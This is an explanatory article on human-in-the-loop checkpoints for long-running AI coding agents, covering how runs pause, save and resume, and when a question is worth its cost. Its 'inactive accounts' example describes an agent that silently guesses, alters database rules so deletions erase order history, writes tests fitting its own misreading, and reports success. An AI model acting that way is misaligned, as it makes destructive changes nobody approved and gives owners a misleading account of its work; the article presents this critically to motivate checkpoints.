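# Human-in-the-loop checkpoints for long-running AI coding agents

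## What a checkpoint is and what problem it addresses

A human-in-the-loop checkpoint is a labelled pause in an AI coding agent's run. The software around the agent saves the state of the work, asks a person a question, and resumes from the saved state once the person answers. Checkpoints are needed because a coding agent may work for hours from a one-sentence instruction, which rarely settles everything the finished program depends on. When the instruction leaves something open, the agent either chooses an interpretation itself or asks. If it chooses wrongly and nobody is told, the mistake ends up in software that appears to work. But asking halts the run and interrupts the person who has to answer. How many such mistakes checkpoints prevent, and whether they make it easier to establish afterwards who decided what, are partly open questions.

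### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task finished. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, stores the conversation and enforces permissions.

A run begins when a person types an instruction. The harness sends it to the model along with a list of tools for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. The model replies with a request to use one of them, say to read the file that defines the customer database. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with its next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long task. It ends when the model replies with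 a message and no tool request, usually a summary of its work.

The loop can run without a person. The model carries nothing from one step to the next except what is in the conversation and the files, so an assumption it makes at the tenth step appears at the eleventh as a line of code or a sentence in the transcript, and looks much like the code that was there before the run began. There is no list of these assumptions unless the agent or the harness keeps one.

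### How long agents work alone

The figure people usually quote for how long a task AI models can finish comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, gives the headline result that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

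METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an agent runs unattended for a week. METR times people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of these measurements, adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a figure used only for illustration, an agent would take eight hours to do a forty-hour task. The week-long estimate is also uncertain. METR's older tasks were too short to measure the strongest models, and it marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The update adds much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue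 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but the human times for the new set are mostly estimates.

OpenAI has published something closer to actual running time. According to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the work of agents at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous work. About 46 hours of agent work in one calendar day is possible only with several agents running in parallel, so the figure does not give the length of a single run. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. This suggests that nobody is monitoring the runs as they happen, because a person can hardly follow four agents step by step. The agents also don't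 always succeed when left alone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

METR designed its older tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so they leave an agent little doubt about what the task-writer wanted. The November update adds a few open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and Faisal reports that the models still did worse than people on these. In one, the models had to design evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none good enough to use. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle a week of work when its instructions leave something out. METR (2026) raised a related doubt about its own measure, asking whether a model with a three-year horizon would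 need the feedback a manager normally gives over three years, or none. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals change along the way.

Faisal reports a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam that agents succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Gaps in the instructions are one plausible reason for the difference, but so are messy code and results that are hard to check, and the calculation does not separate them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but it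 is a reason not to assume that the difficulty disappears as models get stronger.

### What the instruction leaves out

Instructions are underspecified when they omit information needed for a correct result, and ambiguous when they have two or more readings that lead to different results. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *LHAW*, a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones. They also label some gaps benign because agents reliably succeed without the missing information.

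A silent wrong turn is a mistaken assumption that the agent acts on without telling anyone. If the agent states the assumption before it starts, someone has a chance to object.

Suppose a company sells goods through a web service, and its owner tells an agent to "remove inactive accounts". "Inactive" may mean that a customer hasn't logged in or hasn't bought anything, and "remove" may mean archive or delete, so the agent could write four different programs. The instruction also omits the period of inactivity, but the agent can look that up in a project settings file, which gives one year. The owner wants to archive the accounts of customers who have bought nothing for a year, so that the accountant keeps their order history.

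In the run where the agent guesses, each edit is reasonable given the one before. The agent opens the database definition and finds a last-login date in the accounts table. Purchases are in another table. It uses the login date to write a function that returns "inactive" for any account whose last login is more than a year old, and it writes the removal step as a deletion. The database rejects the deletion because order records still point to the accounts. The agent treats this as a technical obstacle and changes the database rules so that deleting an account also deletes its orders. The removal step will now erase those accounts' order history, though nobody decided that it should. The agent then adds an admin page that uses the same function to count inactive accounts, and a nightly job that calls the removal step.

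The agent also writes two tests, and both pass. The first creates an account with a last login 400 days ago and checks that the job deletes it. The second creates an account that logged in ten days ago but last bought something two years ago, and checks that the job keeps it. The owner would count that account as inactive, so the second test passes only because the code is wrong. These tests only check whether the code matches the agent's reading of the instruction, which differs from the owner's. If a programmer later corrects the function, the second test will fail, and the programmer may mistake the correction for a bug.

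The agent reports that it has removed inactive accounts and that all tests pass, which is true under its interpretation of "inactive." The owner discovers the problem when a customer writes to ask where their account went. The customer's order renews automatically every month, so they never need to log in.

Pu and colleagues describe the same spread in their experiments, where missing information "can cascade into downstream failures" once work has begun. They infer this because agents that could ask for the missing information generally still did somewhat worse than agents with complete instructions.

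With a checkpoint, the agent reads the same two tables and stops before it writes anything. It asks whether "inactive" means no login or no purchase for a year, and whether to archive the accounts or delete them. The harness saves the state of the run and notifies the owner, who is in a meeting and answers two hours later that "inactive" means no purchase and that the accounts should be archived. The harness then restores the state and passes the answers to the model, and the run continues. This time the function looks at the orders table, the job marks accounts as archived, and the database rules stay as they were because nothing needs deleting. The test with the recent visitor now expects the opposite result. The checkpoint delayed the run by two hours and took perhaps half a minute of the owner's time, plus whatever time the owner needed to refocus on the meeting.

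It worked because the agent noticed the gap. An agent that never considers purchases won't ask about them, even if the harness provides tools for asking, and its run will look exactly like the run in which the agent guessed.

### Four things called checkpoints or approvals

Vendors use these words loosely. For GitLab, which sells a software development platform, a checkpoint is any point where a person defines the task, reviews an output or approves a decision. At least four mechanisms go by these names, and each addresses the owner's problem differently.

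| Mechanism | What the owner sees | What the owner gives back | Effect on a wrong reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification question | "Does inactive mean no login or no purchase?" | An answer about what they want | The answer corrects it before the agent acts |
| Permission prompt | "Allow this command?", with a deletion command below | Yes or no to one action | The owner may spot it in the command |
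| Plan review | A list of proposed steps | Approval, or changes to the plan | The owner may spot it if the plan spells it out |
| Snapshot | A list of earlier versions of the files | A version to return to | The owner can undo the edits after discovering it |

People mix up clarification questions and permission prompts partly because software can handle both through the same mechanism. In Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, both go through one function, which halts the run until the application returns a response. For a permission prompt, the function receives the name of a tool and the proposed action, and returns "allow" or "deny". For a clarification question, it receives one or more multiple-choice questions and returns the person's choices. Qoder, another coding tool, distinguishes the two by what the user provides: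 a decision on whether to allow an operation, or "the actual answer".

The difference shows when people automate their approvals. Anthropic lets a user approve a kind of action once and skip the prompt for matching actions afterwards. A user who has approved all file edits this way will see no prompt while the agent writes the wrong function, because writing a function is a file edit. A rule that allows or denies edits can't specify what "inactive" means.

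A person can still catch a misunderstanding at a permission prompt, but only after the agent has done the work leading up to the command. In one of Anthropic's sample replies, the person refuses a deletion command and tells the agent that the user wanted the files compressed into an archive instead. This is nearly the same ambiguity as in "remove".

Plan review involves a person before the work starts. GitLab advises teams to make it their main checkpoint. It argues that finished code already reflects the plan's approach, scope and assumptions, and that a reviewer at that stage may catch implementation errors but rarely reverses a bad plan. GitLab also wants a person to set the acceptance criteria and edge cases during plan review, which gives later tests a standard other than the agent's own interpretation of the task. Writing down a criterion for "inactive" would have made the owner choose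 between logins and purchases. For small, reversible changes, GitLab recommends a lighter check, because applying the same oversight to every change slows teams down and they learn to avoid it.

GitLab offers no measurements to support this practical advice. The reasoning is sound if the gap is visible early, but it may not be. A plan that begins "find inactive accounts" repeats the ambiguity, and a reviewer may approve it without noticing. Other gaps appear only partway through the work, such as when a database constraint blocks the deletion of an account that has orders attached.

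In practice, products combine plan review with questions. Anthropic notes that clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, in which Claude explores the code and asks questions before it proposes anything. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar mode. In a thread on its forum, *How can I implement an agent with human-in-the-loop input*, a user wanted an agent that would fix security flaws from a ticket number, pause to ask whether a particular library update was acceptable, and resume with the answer. The reply recommended Plan mode, where the question tool is always on. The tool also exists in the ordinary Agent mode, but the agent "rarely calls it on its own", so the reply suggested adding a standing instruction to use it. One forum reply about one product is thin evidence, but it suggests that Cursor's agent seldom asks questions while it is writing code.

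A snapshot is a stored copy of the files, or of the files and conversation, and it can be taken without asking anyone a question. Rewinding means returning the run to an earlier snapshot and continuing from there. This helps only after somebody has noticed the mistake, and it restores only what the snapshot copied. For example, restoring Tuesday's files does not bring back accounts that a nightly job deleted from the live database on Wednesday.

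A human-in-the-loop checkpoint combines a clarification question with a saved state, which holds everything needed to continue the run later: the conversation, the pending tool call, the files and a record of outside effects. The saved state matters because people answer slowly. In Anthropic's design, the pause can last indefinitely, and if an answer may take longer than the program can reasonably stay running, the program can shut down and resume the session later. Permission prompts and plan review are related mechanisms that sometimes catch the same mistakes, and they also take up the same person's attention.

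## How a run is paused, saved and resumed

Pausing the model at a checkpoint is easy because it does nothing between calls from the harness. It is harder to keep the rest of the run in order until a person answers: the conversation, the half-finished files, the permissions, and any effects the run has already had outside the project folder. Vendors document in some detail how their systems do this, but documentation shows what a system is intended to do, which is weaker evidence than a test of how well it works.

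### One pause, step by step

According to Anthropic, the model in its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user questions by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. Each call can contain one to four questions, each with two to four options. The call has an identifier, and the model cannot continue until it receives a result with the same identifier. An unanswered question therefore remains in the conversation as a call without a result, which the user's answer later supplies.

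When the wait is too long to keep the program running, developers can use a procedure that Anthropic calls deferring. With the "inactive accounts" question, it would go like this:

1. The model requests AskUserQuestion. Before running the tool, Claude Code calls a hook, a small program written by the developer that can allow or block the request.
2. The hook returns "defer". Claude Code ends the turn without running the tool and leaves the request in the stored conversation. It passes the questions and the identifier to the application that started the run, and then it can shut down.
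3. The application shows the owner the questions and waits.
4. When the owner answers, the application starts Claude Code again with the session's identifier. Claude Code loads the conversation, finds the open request and calls the hook a second time.
5. The hook now returns "allow", together with the original questions and the owner's answers. The tool runs, the answers enter the conversation as its result, and the model continues.

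Nothing in the answers tells the model whether the owner took a minute or two days.

The application is responsible for telling the owner that a question is waiting. For approvals, Anthropic suggests a Slack message, an email or a push notification. Claude Code can also notify the user when a background session starts waiting for input, but Anthropic says this happens only while the agent view is open, so an owner in a meeting would probably miss it.

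Deferring works only when another program started the run, not in an interactive session, and only if the question is the sole tool request in that turn. If the model calls AskUserQuestion and requests a file edit in the same reply, Claude Code ignores the deferral and handles the question through its normal permission flow. Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a task, can't use AskUserQuestion. A subagent that discovers the two meanings of "inactive" has to choose one or mention the problem in its report to the main agent.

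If the application resumes the run before the owner has answered, the hook can defer again. But the application mustn't send a new message when it resumes the run, because the model would reply to that message without the answer to its question, and Claude Code wouldn't run the question tool. A colleague who types "any progress?" could therefore make the run continue past the checkpoint without the owner's answer.

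OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, follows a similar cycle for approvals. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that when a run reaches a tool needing approval, it returns a list of pending requests and a saved state. OpenAI's *Results and state* adds that the final output can be empty at that stage because the run hasn't finished. The application turns the state into text, stores it in a file or database, and later rebuilds it in another process, possibly on another machine. The person can approve or reject each request, and a rejection can include a message to the model. This flow has no separate field for an answer, so a developer who wants the agent to ask what "inactive" means has to add one, for example through a custom tool.

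In general terms, the cycle consists of two short routines. The first runs when the agent asks for input, and the second runs when somebody answers.

```
pause(request):
    record = new record with
        id       = request.id
        question = request.questions
        commit   = current commit
        deadline = 17:00
        status   = open
    save conversation, files, record, list of outside effects
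    notify owner
    stop

resume(id, answer):
    load conversation, record, list of outside effects
    if record.status is not open:
        report the late answer to the owner
        stop
    record.status = closed
    fetch new credentials
    changes = files changed since record.commit
    add to conversation as result of id:
        answer, time waited, changes
    return to the agent loop
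```

A commit is a version of the project recorded in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. The commit identifier doesn't cover edits the agent hasn't committed yet, so the pause routine also saves the files. A harness could work without the status check, the new credentials and the list of changes, but each guards against a problem that can arise during the wait.

### The checkpoint record

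The record holds what the owner needs in order to answer and what the harness needs in order to continue. For "inactive accounts", it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Tag | inactive-accounts-1 |
| Questions | (a) Does "inactive" mean no login for a year, or no purchase for a year? (b) Should the job archive these accounts or delete them? |
| Options | (a) No login; no purchase; other. (b) Archive, which keeps the order history; delete, which also erases the orders; other. |
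| Agent's recommendation | (a) No login, because the accounts table already holds that date. (b) Archive, because the owner can reverse it. |
| What depends on the answer | The function that selects accounts, the nightly job, the count on the admin page, both tests |
| Commit | 4f2c9a1 |
| Deadline | 17:00 today |
| If nobody answers | Send a reminder and stay paused. Do not apply the recommendation. |

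The agent recommends the wrong meaning of "inactive" here because the login date is in the first table it opened, which is also what misled it when it guessed. The recommendation still shows the owner what the agent would have done and why, but it would do harm if used as an automatic answer. The entry on what depends on the answer helps the owner judge how much thought the question deserves. After a correction, the agent can use that entry as a list of places to check.

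Existing systems provide only some of these fields. In Claude Code, a question has its text, a short header, a list of options with descriptions, and a setting that allows more than one choice. The developer has to handle the commit, the deadline, the rule for silence and the "other" option. Anthropic recommends adding a free-text choice because the model's options won't always cover what the user wants. The owner might mean "no purchase for a year, except wholesale customers", and without a free-text choice would have to pick an answer that is only nearly right.

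The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has its own format for questions that come from a server (the program that provides a tool) rather than from the model. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) requires each question to include a message explaining why the server needs the information. The server can request text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. It can also propose a default value, which the application should fill in on the form in advance. This default takes effect only when the person submits the form, unlike the default a harness applies without human input when a deadline passes.

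MCP also distinguishes between accepting and submitting an answer, declining explicitly, and cancelling by closing the window or pressing Escape. The specification suggests that the server offer alternatives after a refusal and ask again later after a cancellation. A coding agent's harness needs the same distinction. If it treated a closed window as consent to the recommended option, a person could approve that option for the accounts by pressing Escape accidentally.

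LangGraph, the company LangChain's library for building agents, can check a person's reply against a format the developer defines. According to LangChain, if the reply doesn't fit, LangGraph raises an error and the application can submit a corrected reply to the same paused run. This catches a date typed into a number field, but not a correctly formatted reply based on a misreading of the question.

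Systems also differ in what they do when nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Claude Code sets no time limit either, but by default it deletes stored sessions after 30 days, so someone who returns after a long leave may be unable to resume the run. Temporal, a platform for programs that have to survive crashes and restarts, supports deadlines with timers that keep running through a disruption. A sample agent that Temporal published cancels a risky action if the person rejects it or doesn't answer in time.

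Cancelling suits an unanswered permission prompt, because not deleting a file is a complete and usually safe outcome. A clarification question has no such neutral outcome. If the owner never says what "inactive" means, the harness can abandon the task, keep waiting, or continue with a default. The default is still a guess, though the owner has had a chance to see it. Whether to continue or wait depends on how much harm a delay or a wrong guess would do. The harness should record any default it applies as a default, so that nobody later mistakes it for the owner's decision.

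In the example, a harness could apply a default to the second question while it keeps waiting for an answer to the first. Archiving is a tolerable default because the owner can restore the accounts. A default definition of "inactive" would be riskier, since the agent would go on to build the function, the job and the tests around it. This difference is a reason to store a separate rule for each question.

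### Three ways to store a run

The first design restores the conversation. The harness serialises it (converts it into text that can be stored) and loads it again when the answer arrives. Claude Code and the OpenAI Agents SDK both work this way. The model gets back everything it had read and written, including the observation that purchases are in a separate table. OpenAI's saved state also includes the approvals the person has already given, so a decision to always allow a certain tool still applies after the pause.

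A stored conversation contains only text, so it doesn't preserve running programs. If the agent had started a local copy of the web service to test its changes, that copy won't be running when the harness resumes on another machine. Claude Code also doesn't restore the session's permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without approval, except for plan mode. Anthropic tells developers to set the mode again. If they don't, an agent that could edit files freely before the pause may stop for approval at every edit after it.

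Software updates can also prevent a paused run from resuming, because the stored text has to match the program that reads it. OpenAI recommends that developers who expect long waits keep two versions of its toolkit installed and store a version number with each paused run, so that the application can open an old run with the old version. Somebody then has to maintain the old version until the last run saved with it has finished.

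The second design is durable execution, in which a platform logs every completed step and rebuilds the run from the log. In Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, the program waits at a particular line, using no computing power, while the platform stores its progress. When the answer arrives, Temporal replays the log to find where the program stopped and continues from there. Temporal says this works the same way whether the wait is five seconds or five months. Cloudflare offers a similar waiting step, which can also last for months, for agents that run on its network.

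Replay reuses logged results instead of repeating the work. Temporal's sample code for an agent runs each model call as a separately logged step, so when Temporal replays the log, the program takes the model's recorded reply instead of calling the model again. A model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. If the replay produced a new plan, the owner's answer could be to a question that is not part of that plan.

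Replay works only if the surrounding program takes the same path every time it replays the same log. If a developer reorders the steps while a run is paused, the log may no longer match the program. Temporal logs the steps but not the contents of the project folder. The log may show that a step edited the accounts function, but the file itself has to be restored from Git or a snapshot.

Stop-and-restart is the simplest of the three and needs no special software. The agent writes its question to a file, along with a short account of what it has done and found, then commits its work and exits. The owner adds the answer, and a script starts a new agent, told to read the file and carry on. The new run can use another machine, a newer version of the harness or even a different model. It also starts with a short conversation history.

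The drawback is that the new agent has only the files and the notes. If the first agent ruled out deleting accounts because order records point to them, but didn't write that down, the second may try to delete them. The notes also won't include any assumption that the first agent didn't notice it was making. On the other hand, the new agent has to read the code afresh, and may notice a gap that the first one missed.

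In July 2026, MCP adopted a smaller version of this design, which saves the state of a single tool call rather than an agent's whole run. Previously, a server that needed information from the user sent its question while the application's original request was still open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the request and returns its question with a string that encodes its progress. The application asks the user the question, then sends the request again with the answer and the unchanged string. Because the string contains everything the server needs to continue, the server doesn't have to store anything between requests, and any copy of it can handle the second one.

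| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | Effect of a long wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restored conversation | Everything the model read and wrote, and the open question | Running programs and some settings | File contents in the conversation may be out of date; a software update may make the saved state unreadable |
| Durable execution | The program's position, its timers and the result of each logged step | The files, and anything a step did without logging it | Changes to the program may no longer fit the log |
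| Stop-and-restart | The files and the agent's notes | The conversation, including reasons the agent didn't write down | Small, because the new run reads the current files |

For a wait of a few hours, restoring the conversation seems the best fit for a coding agent, since the conversation holds so much of what the agent has learned. Durable execution is worth the extra engineering when many runs wait at once or a missed deadline would have serious consequences. A harness can also combine the designs by normally restoring the conversation and keeping a record that a new agent can start from if that fails.

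Documentation can't show whether a resumed run does as well as an uninterrupted one. A fair test would give the agent the same answer at the same point in both cases, either immediately or after the harness had saved the run, shut down and restored it. Each version would need many repetitions, because even uninterrupted runs of the same task differ. If the conversation is fully restored and the files haven't changed, there is little reason to expect a difference, since the model receives the same text either way. Resumed runs are more likely to do worse with stop-and-restart, where the result depends on how good the notes are.

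### Work that runs twice

In LangGraph, resuming a paused run can repeat work that the agent has already done. A LangGraph program consists of nodes, which are functions that each carry out one step. A developer pauses the run by calling a function named interrupt inside a node. The call raises an exception, the mechanism programs normally use to report errors, which stops the node before it finishes. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state of the run, but not the line it had reached, so when the run resumes, the node starts again from the beginning. This time the interrupt call returns the person's answer and the node continues.

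Everything before the question therefore happens twice. If the node emails the accountant that the clean-up has begun and then asks the owner what "inactive" means, the accountant gets two emails. If it adds a row to a table, the table may end up with a duplicate row. LangChain warns against repeating the question in a loop inside one node until the answer is valid, because each resumption reruns all the earlier attempts. In nested programs, the inner node and the outer node that called it both restart.

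It could be worse if the node also calls the model to write the question, because the model may word the question differently when the node reruns, or ask about something else. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within a node, so the owner's answer, "archive", could be applied to a question the owner never saw. LangChain doesn't report such a case, but it follows from rerunning the node and matching answers by order. Having the model write the question in an earlier node and saving it before the pause avoids the problem.

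LangChain recommends that any action before the question be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an account's status to "archived" is idempotent, while adding a note to the account isn't. Moving the action after the question or into its own node is safer still, because LangGraph doesn't rerun a node that has finished. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that splitting nodes this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal marker that switches on when a node resumes, but it can't reliably be used to detect resuming because it also switches on when LangGraph retries a node after an error.

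Claude Code has a milder version of the problem. It calls the developer's hook again for the same request when the run resumes. If the hook sends the owner a Slack message each time, the owner gets the question again just after answering it. The hook can avoid this by using the request's identifier to check whether it has already sent the question.

Durable execution avoids repeating steps that the platform has logged as complete, but a crash can happen after an action and before the platform logs it. If the action was sending an email, the platform then tries to send it again. LangChain warns of the same problem when a node fails after changing something outside the program. The outside system has to prevent the duplicate, for example by refusing a second message with the same identifier.

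### Effects outside the saved state

Some actions can cause trouble even if they happen only once. By the time an agent asks a person for input, it may already have sent a message, changed a shared database or started a paid computing job, and rewinding the run doesn't undo any of these.

The best remedy is for the agent to ask before it does anything that reaches beyond the project. If it is unsure what "inactive" means, it can still read tables and draft code while it waits for the owner's answer, since that work is easy to discard. The harness should log each outside effect that does occur, along with a way to counteract it, such as "archived account 1182; to undo, set status to active". A sent email can't be undone, so its entry can only suggest a correction. Even then, the log shows the owner what a rewind would leave in place.

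LangChain describes a workflow in which an outside system both approves and runs a job. The agent should submit the job in one step and save its identifier before pausing. When the run resumes, the agent should check the job's status in that system, because a person may return to the agent before the job is approved. If the job is still pending, the agent should wait again without submitting another.

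### A project that changed during the wait

Suppose that during the two-hour pause, while the owner is in the meeting, a colleague renames the orders table and adds an "archived" column to the accounts table. The agent's conversation is restored exactly as it was saved, so it still contains the old definitions of both tables. The agent then writes a function that uses the orders table's old name and adds a second "archived" column to the accounts table.

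The renamed table will probably cause a visible failure, but the extra column might not. The tests could pass while the agent's job sets one column and the rest of the service reads the other, in which case the pause would have introduced a new error that goes unnoticed.

LangChain advises rereading outside information after a long pause and before changing anything, rather than assuming that the earlier situation still holds. In a code project, the harness compares the commit in the checkpoint record with the current commit and gives the agent a list of changed files along with the owner's answer, so the agent only has to reread the changed files that matter. If no changed file touches accounts or orders, the agent can continue straight away.

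Sometimes the change affects the question itself. If the colleague's new column comes with a rule that the service must never delete accounts, the owner no longer has a choice between archiving and deleting. If the colleague has added a third kind of inactivity, the owner chose from an incomplete list. In either case, the agent should explain the new situation to the owner and ask again instead of applying the old answer. To help catch these cases, the harness can check whether any files listed in the entry on what depends on the answer have changed.

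Giving the agent its own copy of the project, on a separate branch, keeps changes made elsewhere from affecting its files. But the agent still finishes its work against the old tables, so the conflict doesn't appear until someone merges the two versions.

### Expired credentials

An agent often needs passwords or access tokens to use a database or a code-hosting service. Many tokens expire within hours, so a run that pauses in the morning and resumes in the afternoon may fail at its first command. Saving the token with the conversation doesn't help once the token has expired, and it leaves a secret in a file for as long as the run is paused.

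The remedy is to leave credentials out of the saved state and fetch new ones on resumption. OpenAI lets the application supply fresh data when it rebuilds a run, and warns developers not to put secrets in the part the toolkit stores. By default, the toolkit also removes the keys it uses for logging. MCP requires servers that need a password or key to send the user to a web page rather than use an ordinary form, so that the secret doesn't pass through the application or the model.

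A tool can also be missing when the run resumes, for instance because the service that provides it isn't connected. If the pending request is for that tool, Claude Code reports the problem and keeps the request open. The developer can reconnect the tool and try again, or explicitly drop the request, which returns an error to the model as the result. Anthropic notes that in older versions, sending a new prompt at this point dropped the request without returning a result.

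Security rules can make long waits a problem. MCP's saved string passes through the user's application, where somebody could alter it or send it again later. MCP therefore requires servers to protect the string against tampering whenever it affects what a user may do, and advises them to tie it to one user and one request and give it a short lifetime. If the string expires after one hour and the owner is in a two-hour meeting, the server will reject the owner's answer. To avoid losing the answer, a harness can keep it in its own record. Once the string has expired, the harness can start the tool request again, and should supply the stored answer only if the server asks the same question.

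### Conversations too long to restore

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a run of many hours can exceed that limit. Claude Code handles this with compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. If compaction happens shortly before or after a pause, the summary may keep the question but omit the reason for it. The agent would then learn that "inactive" means no purchase, but would no longer know that the database blocks the deletion of accounts with orders.

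Developers can use a hook to add instructions for the summary or to block compaction. A sensible instruction would be to keep every open question, its options and the findings that led to it. Blocking compaction helps only while there is still room in the context window.

The checkpoint record is the better safeguard because the harness stores it outside the conversation and can insert it in full beside the owner's answer. The record should include both the question's wording and the reason for asking it. If the conversation has become too long or muddled to be useful, the harness can discard it and start a new agent from the record and the files. How well this stop-and-restart design works depends mostly on the quality of the record.

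### Two answers to one question

If the harness sends a question to a shared channel, more than one person may answer it. For example, the owner might say "archive", and ten minutes later the accountant, who knows of a legal duty to erase old customer data, might say "delete". An answer may also come too late, as when the owner replies at 17:05 but the harness applied a default at 17:00.

When a developer's hooks disagree about a tool request, Claude Code follows a fixed order of precedence: refusal, deferral, request for confirmation, then permission. When both a hook and the application can answer a permission prompt, it takes whichever decision comes first. Neither rule suits the owner and the accountant, because "archive" isn't a more cautious form of "delete" if the law requires deletion, and the first person to answer may not be the one entitled to decide.

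MCP's protections limit how long an answer remains valid and who can submit it, but they don't guarantee that a server accepts it only once. A server that needs that guarantee has to enforce it itself. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a design in which an answer arrives as a signal that changes a value the waiting program is checking. A second signal could overwrite the first answer unless the developer guards against it.

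A related risk is that two parallel branches of a run may pause for answers at the same time, and an answer can be matched to the wrong question. When an application answers both questions at once, LangGraph requires it to attach each answer to its question's identifier. OpenAI lets a person settle some pending requests and leave others open. The settled ones can then proceed, and the run pauses again for the rest.

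Before it asks a question, a harness needs a rule for handling answers that truly conflict. The record should name the person who may decide, and the harness should close the question in a single operation so that two answers arriving together can't both be accepted. It should still keep any later answer. The accountant's message includes information the owner didn't have, so the harness should pause the run again before the nightly job goes live and show the owner both answers.

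## The theory of when a question is worth its cost

A harness that can pause and resume a run still needs a rule for when to pause it. An agent that asks about every open detail takes up the owner's day, but if it never asks, it has to guess. Under decision theory, the agent should ask when an answer is expected to prevent more loss than asking causes. For "inactive accounts", this calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in the inputs.

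### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning an answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the idea in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to tell a company one uncertain fact for a fee. The most the company should pay is the profit it expects with the fact minus the profit it expects without it. Since the company has to decide whether to pay before it hears the fact, it averages over everything the clairvoyant might reveal, weighting each possibility by how likely it thinks it is.

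In Howard's example, a company was bidding for a contract and knew neither its own costs nor the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, because the company could use it to bid just low enough to win. So the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to what is worth asking. An agent may have no idea which of two names the owner would prefer for a function, but renaming it takes seconds, so the question isn't worth an interruption.

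The clairvoyant is never wrong, so the value of its answer is also an upper limit on the value of an answer from any real source, including an owner who replies in a hurry.

For agents built on language models, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the calculation like this:

```
VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)
```

In this formula, q is a question, y is a possible answer, and P(y) is the probability of getting that answer. b is the set of probabilities that represents the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and b_y is the updated set after answer y. V is the expected result of the best action under a given set of beliefs, and the sum is over all possible answers. The agent asks the question if VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of asking, and otherwise continues working.

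### The "inactive accounts" question in minutes

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, and L the time the owner loses if it is. As an invented example, suppose that p is 0.3, L is 50 minutes of rework, and a question takes 5 minutes of the owner's time.

If the agent guesses, the expected loss is pL, or 0.3 × 50 = 15 minutes. If it asks and the owner always answers correctly, the loss is the 5 minutes spent on the question.

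The owner's answer may also be wrong, perhaps because the owner misread the question. Let e be the probability of a wrong answer, and suppose it is 0.1. When the answer is wrong, the agent follows it and somebody has to do the same 50 minutes of rework. Asking now therefore takes c + eL on average, or 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10 minutes, which is still less than 15.

The break-even point is where the two costs are equal:

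```
pL = c + eL
p  = e + c/L
```

With these figures, the threshold is 0.1 + 5/50 = 0.2, so the agent should ask if its guess is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If the owner never makes mistakes, the threshold falls to 10%. If the owner is more likely to be wrong than the agent (e > p), the agent shouldn't interrupt even if the question costs nothing.

The 5 minutes cover reading the question, thinking about it and getting back to other work, but not the delay to the run. Researchers have measured how long those steps take people. If nobody needs the clean-up before tomorrow, a two-hour wait does no harm. But if each hour of delay hurt the business as much as losing 5 minutes of the owner's time, asking would be equivalent to losing 20 minutes in all, and the agent should guess. A harness can reduce the harm from waiting by giving the agent other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

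Questions also take less time each when they share an interruption. Suppose the owner spends 4 of the 5 minutes breaking off and refocusing, so a second question adds only 1 minute. If a wrong guess on it would also waste 50 minutes, its break-even probability is 0.1 + 1/50 = 0.12. Once the agent has a reason to interrupt the owner about "inactive", it should probably ask about archiving and deleting as well, even if it wouldn't have interrupted for that alone. Answers can also be worth more together than separately, as Howard found for the bidder's two unknowns, though the extra value in his example was small.

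### When rewinding is cheaper than asking

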